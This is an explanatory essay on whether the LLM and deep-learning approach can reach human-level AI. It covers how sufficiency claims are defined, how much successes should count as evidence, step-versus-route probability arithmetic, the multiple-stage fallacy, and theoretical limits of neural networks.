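# Evidence That an AI Research Approach Will Reach Human-Level Intelligence

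## What is claimed when an approach is said to lead to human-level AI

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried several approaches to building a machine as intelligent as a person. An approach, or paradigm, is a shared set of methods and assumptions about how to build intelligence, broader than any one system. In the 1970s the leading approach was symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote down human knowledge as explicit rules. Today it is deep learning, in which a network of simple units adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output fits a body of data. Its best-known products are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers in both periods have said that their approach would lead to human-level AI. That claim covers problems nobody has solved yet, so good progress so far does not settle it.

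In 2026, people who know the technology equally well disagree about the claim. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's usual name for human-level AI, had arrived or was close. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in December that the next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks LLMs are a dead end and left Meta to build something else at a start-up, AMI Labs,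 according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

Opinion varies more within the large laboratories than their announcements suggest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls the likely form of a human-level system "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". It also acknowledges that progress under the current paradigm may reach its limits by the end of the decade.

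### Language models, scaling and the alternatives

An LLM starts as a neural network with random settings. Engineers feed it text from the web and from books, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly shifts each of the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units, in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. Further training turns it into an assistant. People, and increasingly other AI models, rate its answers, and the developers adjust it towards the answers that rate well. Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward signal. For example, the model attempts a programming task many times,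 and the training makes attempts like those that passed the tests more likely in future. Finally, the developers freeze the parameters, so the model does not change as people use it. A system's architecture is its structure, as distinct from its training method and data. Nearly all LLMs use the same architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017.

Scaling means improving a system by adding computation, data and parameters while keeping its basic design the same. Laboratories took it up because the gains are regular. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that raising all three inputs in the right proportions smoothly lowers the error in predicting text, following a power law. Roughly, the error is L = a·C^(−b), where C is the computation spent on training and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. Each doubling of C therefore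 multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). If b were 0.05, a doubling would remove a little over 3% of the error, and halving the error would take twenty doublings, or about a million times the computation. The law predicts error on text, and treating that as a measure of intelligence requires a further assumption. OpenAI comes close to making this assumption in an essay of November 2026, which called perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next word. A value of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

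Those who favour other approaches often start by pointing out how much experience current systems need. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a teenager in Florida, who can take the driving test after 50 supervised hours, with the system in Waymo's driverless cars, which has driven more than 200 million miles. Waymo's system is not an LLM, so the comparison counts against current machine learning in general.

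LeCun's alternative centres on world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment changes, including in response to actions. A system can use such a model to compare possible actions before taking one. Advocates of reinforcement learning from experience want a system to learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions, with little or no text or other human-prepared data. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules used in older AI systems.

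Any of these could be said to lead to human-level AI, and the claim is no easier to support for one than for another. In a Chinese survey of the field, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that "world model" has become a label for whatever current systems lack, and that nobody knows whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

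### Four claims of different strength

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looks for "cruxes", questions whose answers lead people to different forecasts. Its capability crux is whether more computation and data will carry existing deep learning to AGI or whether AGI needs something fundamentally new. This question has two parts. The first is whether the regular gains from scaling will continue at larger sizes. The second is whether the resulting abilities add up to general intelligence, which a person can doubt even if they are confident that the gains will continue.

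LLMs drafted most of the paper's prose, which its four authors then checked, and the text still places LeCun at Meta. The paper is more useful as a survey of published positions than as evidence for any of them.

Optimists, as Sarma and colleagues describe them, argue that the scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, that no principle says they must fail at a particular size, and that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of human writing. Doubters reply that current systems lack world models and causal reasoning, and that developers will run out of good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. The optimists' position also includes "incremental architectural improvements along the way", and the milder doubters expect "improved architectures" to bridge the gap, so these two groups disagree largely about whether a future improvement will count as small.

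It helps to separate four claims that people often run together:

- Scaling alone suffices. More computation, data and parameters will reach human-level AI with the present design and training methods.
- Scaling plus incremental changes suffices. The design needs additions and repairs, but nobody has to replace it.
- The approach will be one component. The eventual system will contain something like an LLM along with a major part that comes from elsewhere.
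- The approach is worth pursuing. Work on it will produce useful systems or knowledge, whatever the eventual system looks like.

A sufficiency claim is a claim that an approach, pursued further, will reach human-level AI without a different approach replacing it. Of the four claims, only those about scaling alone and scaling plus incremental changes are sufficiency claims. The distinction matters because there is so much evidence for the weaker claims. Hundreds of millions of users and a great deal of useful software show that LLMs were worth pursuing, and that would still be true if LLMs stalled next year.

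Public statements are often hard to place among the four. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", in a post that the Longterm Wiki summarises. That is a sufficiency claim, but OpenAI could "know how to build" AGI and still plan many changes. LeCun has said "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". With the word "just", he denies only that scaling alone suffices, and plenty of people at OpenAI could agree. When he describes LLMs as a dead end, he seems to deny that they will even be a component. Survey questions can be ambiguous in the same way, as when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers in 2025 about "scaling up current AI approaches".

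Papers have the same problem. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that AGI is unlikely to emerge from scaling LLMs alone, because they need vast amounts of data and cost so much to train and run. The need for data affects what such systems can learn, but the cost mostly affects who could afford them, since an extremely expensive system could still reach human level. *Position* (2026), which favours agentic systems (LLMs that plan, use tools and act over many steps), argues against the view that scaling a single model is enough for AGI, and quotes a 2022 DeepMind paper by Reed and colleagues as an example of that view. But Reed and colleagues said only that scaling could produce an agent capable on "a large number of tasks" and quick to learn more, which is well short of human-level AI.

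LLMs could also lead to human-level AI indirectly, by helping to invent a different kind of system that reaches it. This route fits none of the four claims neatly. The sufficiency claim for LLMs would be false, yet someone who had bet on the LLM laboratories might still win the bet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects models that are good at coding and research to produce the next generation of models. Sarma and colleagues record the opposite worry, that current systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would surpass them. Altman said in November 2026 that OpenAI already uses its own AI to speed up work on its next models, but has "absolutely" not let AI design and improve models without human supervision, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*奥特曼宣布AGI已实现*, 2026).

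### What would count as human-level

Whether an approach can lead to human-level AI depends on how human-level AI is defined. OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as a system that acts with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at "most economically valuable work", in the Longterm Wiki's wording. Hassabis gave a far more demanding definition at Davos in January 2026, which Marcus (2026) transcribes with approval in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. He said an AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all". It would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, not merely solve a problem that someone else had posed, and it would have to found a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence, with elite athletes as the standard.

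Suppose an LLM-based system does accounting, programming and legal drafting better than most professionals, but has never originated a theory and cannot control a body. It arguably meets OpenAI's definition, although Sarma and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means. It clearly fails Hassabis's definition, which also requires matching the best human in every field, something no single person can do. An OpenAI researcher who says the approach is sufficient and a DeepMind researcher who says it isn't might therefore agree about everything the system can and cannot do.

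Other definitions give even more varied answers. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. If he is right, the sufficiency claim came true years ago. Sarma and colleagues describe work by Hendrycks and colleagues, who score a model against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains taken from the psychology of intelligence testing. GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%, with severe deficits in long-term memory. This kind of scoring helps identify what is missing, though the average hides how uneven the profile is. Altman himself held in November that no clear line separates having AGI from not having it.

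When asking whether an approach is enough to reach human-level AI, it is best to take the term to mean a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, which excludes athletics. Such a system must be able to do more than a majority of paid tasks, but it doesn't have to be a genius in every field.

### What counts as the same approach

A sufficiency claim also needs a definition of what the approach includes, and LLMs have changed a good deal since the argument about them began. In 2020 an LLM was a transformer that had learned to predict text. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. They have added tools, such as web search and the ability to run programs, and stores of notes that serve as memory. They have also built a harness around the model, which is the software that lets it work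 for hours as an agent. According to a secondary compilation, Aivora AI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* (2026), Altman said in April 2026 that when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does something amazing for him, he does not always know how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the harness.

Writers on the dispute disagree about what counts as part of the current approach. Sarma and colleagues include tools, document retrieval and step-by-step reasoning in the view that the current approach suffices. *Position* treats agentic systems as the way past the limits of scaling a single model. If a coding agent finishes a long project by itself, one reader can therefore credit the current approach while another concludes that the model alone was not enough, even if they agree on how the agent works.

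Continual learning is the hardest case to classify. Hassabis named it in April 2026 as one of the problems still to solve before AGI, along with memory and reasoning. An LLM's parameters stay fixed after training, so a model that updated them after each day's experience would be a departure. If it kept the transformer and the initial training on text, most LLM researchers would probably call the change incremental, but an advocate of learning from experience might call it an admission that the LLM approach was not enough.

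If "the approach" means deep learning, LeCun and Altman are backing the same one. LeCun's preferred design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns to predict compressed summaries of what it observes rather than individual words or pixels, but it is still deep learning. If "the approach" means only text prediction, the laboratories abandoned it when they adopted reinforcement learning. A claim about the approach can't be tested if its defenders broaden the definition after every addition or its sceptics narrow it after every success.

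The remedy is to specify beforehand which parts of the approach must stay. For the LLM approach, a reasonable specification is a large network that gets most of its general knowledge from predicting text and is then trained further with reinforcement learning. Such a network would still fit if it were given tools and a notebook, but a system that planned with a separately trained world model and used an LLM only to converse would not. If that system reached human-level intelligence, it would support the claim that LLMs are a component of human-level AI and refute the claim that they are enough on their own.

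### How much a success should count

Once the target and the approach are fixed, a new result can count for or against the claim that the approach suffices. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly. It is the probability of the result if the approach suffices, divided by the probability of the same result if the approach stalls short of human level. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the approach suffices after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

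The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An approach starts with a 20% probability of sufficing, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). It then passes a milestone that it had a 90% chance of passing if it suffices and a 60% chance if it stalls later. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375, a probability of 27%. If an approach that stalls had only a 10% chance of passing, the ratio would be 9, which would raise the odds to 2.25, a probability of 69%.

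| Chance of passing if the approach suffices | Chance of passing if it stalls | Likelihood ratio of a pass | 20% becomes, after a pass | 20% becomes, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |

Most impressive demonstrations resemble the upper row. A milestone that developers can reach this year is usually some way short of human level, so an approach that will later stall can often reach it too. Developers also choose what to announce, and even a laboratory whose approach will stall has some successes to report. The last column matters as much as the others, because failing a milestone that even a stalling approach passes more often than not cuts the probability from 20% to 6%, a far larger change in the odds than passing it produces.

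Mathematics is a good test of how people assign these numbers. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. According to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because those tasks involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much harder to predict. On that view, even an approach that was going to stall would produce the theorems, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and LeCun has little reason to change his mind. Hassabis made a similar point in January when he said that it did not matter how many Erdős problems (open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) a system solved. Both men may be right,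 but it is easy to explain a result after it has happened. Someone who predicted in 2023 that LLMs would never prove a new theorem, and who now says that theorems were always going to be easy for them, has failed to revise their beliefs after a wrong prediction.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further and argues that benchmark gains are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the available tests do not cover all of those requirements. That seems too strong. A success with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence, but six independent successes of that strength would raise a probability of 20% to 74%. The successes are not independent, however. An approach that will stall late still passes all the early milestones, so once it has passed five of them, the sixth is nearly certain whether or not the approach suffices.

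Stronger evidence would be a result that a stalling approach probably could not produce. Sarma and colleagues propose observing whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more perform robustly on problems unlike their training data, on causal inference and on long chains of steps. They concede that nobody yet knows how to design tests that separate real generalisation from very skilful interpolation between familiar examples. Until someone does, well-informed people can see the same successes and still disagree about as much as before. For example, the milestone in the upper row of the table raises one researcher's estimate from 20% to 27% and a colleague's from 50% to 60%.

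## Confidence in each step and confidence in the whole route

A research team usually knows much more about its next goal than about later ones. Step confidence is the probability that the team will meet its next technical goal, such as a model that can work unaided for a day. Route confidence is the probability that the approach as a whole will reach human-level AI. A team that has met its last five goals has good reason to expect to meet the sixth, which probably resembles them. But the route also includes steps that nobody has thought of yet, and the approach may lead to something other than human-level AI.

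### The first step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that optimism about AI rested on limited early results, and called this mistake the "first step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of symbolic AI, took up the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have from the start been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

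Calling a result a first step towards human-level AI assumes that a path leads from that result to human-level AI, which the result alone can't establish. Dreyfus made the same point about hills, arguing that a climber who has gained height all morning has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing.

Mitchell gives examples of AI systems that were praised as first steps. Admirers called Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, the first step of an AI revolution. IBM presented its question-answering system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, got similar praise. Deep Blue worked by searching through chess positions and scoring them with hand-tuned rules, and almost none of that went into GPT-3. So if GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, Deep Blue was at best a step on a different route.

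Mitchell's version of the fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where she spoke, describes the mistake as thinking that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards general AI. Dreyfus objected to inferring eventual success from early progress, while Mitchell objects to the assumption that every gain moves a system forward along a single line. Her objection applies more strongly to Deep Blue, which could only play chess, than to an LLM, which can translate, program and summarise with the same network. But a broad system can still have serious gaps, such as GPT-5's in long-term memory, and getting better at programming won't necessarily close them.

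Her other three fallacies help explain why people misjudge how far along a route they are:

- People assume that what is easy for them is easy for machines. In fact computers found chess and difficult mathematics easier than walking down a crowded pavement. A field can therefore finish the tasks that look hardest and still have most of the difficulty ahead of it.
- Researchers use "wishful mnemonics", a term from the computer scientist Drew McDermott for names that promise more than a program delivers. A test with "reading comprehension" in its title measures a limited version of that skill, and a model can score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.
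- Most AI research assumes that intelligence is all in the brain. If thinking depends on having a body, a route that never gives the machine one has a missing step that its planners did not list.

Lists of missing steps can be wrong too. In 2021, Mitchell included carrying on a conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines. Chatbots have since become fluent through more training on text, without anyone first solving the problem of common sense to the critics' satisfaction.

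The first step fallacy is to assume that early success guarantees an approach will reach human-level intelligence. Early success can still be evidence that it will, and Dreyfus went too far when he concluded that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI.

The monkey is a persuasive example because everyone already knows that climbing trees has nothing to do with space travel. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres in 1926. A monkey can climb higher than that, but later rockets reached the moon. The height gained gave observers no reason to prefer the rocket, but they had an excellent reason if they understood that a rocket carries its own oxygen and gets its thrust from its exhaust, and so can work where there is no air. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio of an early success depends on whether the later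 steps rely on the same mechanism as the early ones.

### The arithmetic of ten steps

Suppose a route has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A team could be right to feel confident about every step in its plan and still be more likely to fail than to succeed. The plan is probably also incomplete. If three unlisted steps turn up, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance of completing the route falls to 0.35 × 0.7³, or about 12%.

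Independence is a strong assumption here, because steps within one approach tend to succeed or fail for shared reasons. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that the approach is fundamentally sound, in which case every step has a 99% chance of success, and a 20% chance that it is flawed, in which case every step has a 54% chance. Seen from the start, each step still has a 90% chance, since 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90. The chance of completing the route is now

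0.8 × 0.99^10 + 0.2 × 0.54^10 ≈ 0.72.

The same confidence in each step is therefore compatible with 35% or 72% confidence in the whole route, depending on how the steps are related. Asking a researcher how sure she is of each step will not reveal which figure is right.

The shared cause also changes how much she should learn from early success. If the steps are independent, five successes raise the chance of finishing from 35% to 59%, but only because fewer steps remain. The sixth step still has a 90% chance of success. With a shared cause, five successes also make it very likely that the approach is sound, so the sixth step's chance of success rises to about 98% and the chance of finishing to 94%. If the first step failed instead, the probability that the approach is sound would drop from 80% to 8%.

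Dreyfus's worry corresponds to a different case, in which one necessary step is unrelated to the rest, as if the shared-cause example had an independent eleventh step with a 30% chance of success.

| Route | Chance of completing it at the start | After five successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent steps at 90% | 35% | 59% |
| Ten steps at 90% with a shared cause | 72% | 94% |
| The same ten, plus an unrelated step at 30% | 22% | 28% |

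The chance of completing this last route can't go above 30% until somebody makes progress on the eleventh step, however many of the first ten succeed. People who think LLMs lack some essential ability that better text prediction won't supply have a picture like this in mind, so they can consistently watch a long run of successes without changing their minds much. People who think the methods that solved the earlier problems will also solve the remaining ones are using the shared-cause picture, and they can be consistent too. The two groups disagree about whether an eleventh step exists, and successes on the first ten are little evidence either way.

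A step may also have more than one possible solution. If three independent solutions each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%, since all three fail only one time in eight. But assuming independence can mislead here, as it can with steps. If all three depend on the same unproven idea, the chance may be little better than 50%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns against making an outcome look probable by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent ways, each with a 10% chance, would give a 65% chance that at least one works, but if they all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%.

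### Ten factors and a deadline

The best-known attempt to do this arithmetic for AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a contest entry by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. They estimate the chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They name ten things that must happen, give each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

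| What must happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% | Method |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% | Method |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% | Method and chips |
| Someone invents cheap, good robots and scales them up | 60% | 2.3% | Robotics |
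| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | Industry |
| Regulation does not derail the project | 70% | 0.7% | Politics |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% | Politics |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% | World events |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% | World events |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% | World events |

The multiplication is correct, but only the first two factors are purely about method, and their product is 24%. The other factors, which range from running costs to pandemics, reduce that by a further factor of 60, to 0.4%. Sceptics who cite the 0.4% as a verdict on deep learning are therefore relying mostly on forecasts about chip factories, robots, Taiwan and the economy.

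The third factor is harder to classify because it depends on both the price of computation and how much computation the algorithms need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are very unsure about the amount needed, and their range for early AGIs spans nine orders of magnitude, from 10^16 to 10^25 operations per second. A better algorithm would need less computation, so part of the 16% reflects confidence in the method. If all of it did, the three factors would come to 3.8%, and much of the shortfall would still be about cost. An approach that produced a human-level system costing $1,000 an hour would fail their test, but the claim that the approach is sufficient for human-level intelligence would be true.

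Their reasons for the two algorithm estimates are mainly about time. They give the algorithms a 60% chance because two decades is short, easier problems have taken longer than expected, and AI scientists have often been overconfident. They give fast learning a 40% chance because some skills need feedback from the real world. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight, but a driverless car has to learn partly on real roads, and an AI swimming instructor could not realistically practise on thousands of children at once. These are reasonable grounds for expecting delay, but they have little bearing on which approach will supply the algorithms or whether deep learning will reach a limit.

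The deadline matters a great deal because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think transformative AGI is substantially more likely in the years after 2043. A sufficiency claim has no deadline, so an approach that reached human level in 2050 would satisfy the claim but count as a failure in their table. The first factor also covers algorithms from any approach, so on their numbers the chance that LLMs in particular supply the algorithms by 2043 is at most 60%. The essay contains no estimate of LLMs' share of that figure.

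### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of the essay said that its method would make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had earlier named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the 2016 Republican nominee and badly underestimated his chances. If the odds are even at each of six stages, the chance of surviving all of them is less than 2%.

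*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, blogging as jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of how multiplying the probabilities of successive stages goes wrong. Forecasters should estimate each stage's probability assuming all the earlier stages have succeeded, but they tend to estimate it from the world as they now see it. Even those who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than seeing one. Forecasters also forget that there may be several ways past a stage. And because most people dislike giving extreme probabilities, anyone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages. Ten factors must average about 93% to multiply to 50%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's factors average about 58%.

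Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result, and they ask whether theirs is a trick. They answer that they worded the steps generically, so no step requires a particular algorithm and alternative routes already count. They also say they used conditional probabilities. For instance, they expect chip factories and power stations to be built much faster in a world on course for transformative AGI than otherwise, and the 46% reflects that.

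This defence works better for some factors than for others. They put the chance of derailment by war at 30%, largely because so much chip production is in Taiwan. But the war estimate is conditional on the fifth factor, a massive expansion of chip production, which would probably spread production across more countries, so 30% looks too high. When a critic raised this with them, they acknowledged that they might have stayed too close to today's distribution of factories.

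Treating quantities as requirements that must each be met can also understate the chance of success. Computation and algorithms trade off against each other, so a disappointing result in one doesn't have to end the project if the other goes well. Suppose overall progress is the sum of five independent quantities, each varying symmetrically around its average. If the project needs only an above-average total, its chance of success is 50%. Requiring all five to be above average would lower that to 1/2^5, or about 3%.

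The table is also lopsided, with five factors for events that could derail the project and none for events that could rescue it. One critic proposed adding three rescue events at 5% each: an international race, a very expensive AGI that makes the missing discoveries, and an investment boom. Adding them raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. The authors agreed that they had not given such events an explicit probability and that it would be reasonable to do so.

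They also argue that 0.4% is a less confident forecast than it appears, because it comes from ten quite uncertain estimates. This is right only if the uncertainties are independent. Ten tosses of a fair coin will almost never all come up heads. But if a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, each toss has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a run of ten. Much of the uncertainty about AI is like this second case, because the same unknowns affect many of the steps.

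Multiplication itself is still valid, because the probability that a series of things all happen equals the product of their conditional probabilities. Kaufman defends the method on those grounds, in response to Yudkowsky, who had singled out his estimate of the chances of cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replies that he did condition each stage on the previous ones and saw only one serious path to revival. He concedes that it is hard to imagine yourself in a world where several surprises have already happened, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. But he notes that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total. He adds that Yudkowsky had two examples of failure, which is too few to show that the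 method usually misleads.

Kaufman doesn't discuss one limit of the comparison with businesses. A shop can observe thousands of visitors at every stage and correct its estimates, but no approach has yet reached human-level AI, so the numbers for the late stages come from judgement alone. For AI, the method is most useful for finding out which step people disagree about, and is much less reliable for estimating a final percentage.

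### Unsure of every step, sure of the route

Conversely, a researcher may doubt every particular next step and still be confident that the approach will reach human-level intelligence. This is sometimes reasonable. A casino has little idea who will win the next spin of the roulette wheel, but its profit is the sum of many bets and doesn't depend on any single spin. On an American wheel, the house wins an even-money bet 20 times in 38, barely more than half. Yet after 10,000 one-dollar bets it expects to be about $526 ahead, with a typical variation of about $100, so it is almost certain to have made money.

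A researcher can likewise be fairly confident of solving a series of problems while being unsure of each experiment, if each problem has enough different candidate solutions. For example, she might face ten problems in a row, each with five independent candidate solutions that each have a 50% chance of working. Any single experiment then has no better than even odds, but the chance that at least one of the five solutions works is 97% for each problem, and the chance of solving all ten problems is 73%. With only one candidate per problem, the chance of solving all ten would be 0.1%.

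Having several candidate ideas for a step supports confidence in AI only if they would fail for different reasons. Five variants of one training method are closer to one candidate than to five. The team also needs enough money and time to try another idea after a failure, and it must be able to tell when an idea has failed. At least one candidate must also be able to solve each step, because persistence alone doesn't help if none can. Ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, produce at least one success 97% of the time. If there is a 40% chance that the problem has no solution within the approach, that figure falls to 58%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 60%.

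A researcher who is unsure of every step needs a reason from outside those steps to believe that solutions exist. This might be a theoretical argument that the approach is capable of the whole task, or a trend that has continued while engineers replaced one technique after another. A team's record of always finding a solution is weaker evidence, because its methods may have suited those particular problems.

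Alternative solutions also count towards confidence in an approach only if they belong to it. Suppose there are three independent ways to give a system continual learning, each with a 50% chance of working: updating an LLM's parameters after each day's work, giving it a much better external memory, or replacing it with a different kind of system that learns from experience. The chance that at least one works is 87.5%. Only the first two keep the LLM approach, so the chance of solving the problem with LLMs is 75%. If there are ten such independent problems, the chance of solving them all is 26% with all three ways available, but 6% with LLMs alone. A laboratory willing to switch to the third way can reasonably have the higher confidence in its own future, but not in LLMs.

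## Arguments from theory: what is possible in principle

Theory is one possible basis for confidence that an approach will reach human-level intelligence. Some theorists argue that neural networks can do anything a brain can, and others argue that no machine ever will. Either kind of argument supports or refutes the claim that a particular approach is sufficient only if it applies to that approach. Theorists might use such an argument to answer four questions. Can the system represent the needed behaviour, meaning that some setting of its parameters would produce it? Can any training procedure find that setting? Can one find it with the data and computation people could obtain? Does the developers' training method actually find it?

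A network can be big enough to represent a rule, and have enough data to identify it, but still fail to learn it through gradient descent, the standard training method. In one puzzle, someone secretly picks about half of 100 switches, and a lamp lights whenever an odd number of the chosen switches are up. A learner sees random settings of all 100 switches, each with the state of the lamp, and has to learn to predict the lamp. A network with about 100 units in one layer can represent the rule. Slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to identify the right subset among 2^100 possibilities, and a computer can do it almost instantly by solving simultaneous equations. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) showed that gradient descent makes almost no progress on problems like this, because it adjusts the parameters in nearly the same direction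 whichever switches were chosen.

### The brain as an existence proof

The most common theoretical argument for optimism is that the human brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so at least one arrangement of matter can produce it. The brain also runs on about 20 watts and learns a language in a few years, so intelligence does not require enormous amounts of energy or data.

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that a different arrangement of matter will achieve it. Birds proved that flight was possible, yet people who built flapping wings failed for centuries to fly. Supporters of any approach can cite the brain. Supporters of symbolic AI did so through the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that people and computers are both intelligent because they manipulate symbols. Supporters of deep learning can point to a closer likeness,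 since the units of a neural network are loosely modelled on neurons. But a brain also has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, keeps learning as it acts, and controls a body. Nobody knows which of these differences matter, so the likeness is at most a mild reason to favour deep learning in general, and no reason to prefer LLMs to LeCun's world models.

Extending the argument from matter to computers requires another premise. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reply that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that the simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting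 particles, which nobody can measure. That is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but no leading laboratory plans to do so. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that a brain might be simulable in principle, and deny only that anyone could obtain the model.

### What a network can represent

The universal approximation theorem is the mathematical result that optimists about neural networks cite most often. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. In the form that Landgrebe and Smith give, it concerns any continuous function f defined on a closed and bounded region K of n-dimensional space, and any continuous function σ that is not a polynomial. For every margin of error ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer,

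g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b),

whose output differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point x in K. A, b and C hold the network's parameters. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies σ, and the output is a weighted sum of the results.

If intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from what a person perceives to what they do, then by the universal approximation theorem some neural network can approximate it as closely as desired. But the theorem does not limit the number of hidden units. With 300 yes-or-no inputs there are about 2 × 10^90 possible cases, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, and a network that memorised every case separately would satisfy the theorem. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem also does not establish whether training on finite data would ever find the right parameters. It therefore addresses only whether a network can represent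 the behaviour. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials have the same property, and nobody has concluded from this that fitting polynomials leads to human-level AI.

Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that neural networks cannot produce general intelligence at any scale because they are static function approximators. The argument is conceptual and does not prove such a limit. However, one pass through a transformer, from the input text to the next token, does compute a fixed function in a fixed number of layers, and theorists have worked out quite precisely which computations that restriction rules out.

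In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits of a fixed depth, from a class called TC⁰, can do anything a transformer can do in one pass, provided the transformer's internal numbers have only moderate precision. A transformer processes its whole input in parallel, which makes it fast to train, but the number of sequential steps in a pass doesn't grow with the length of the input.

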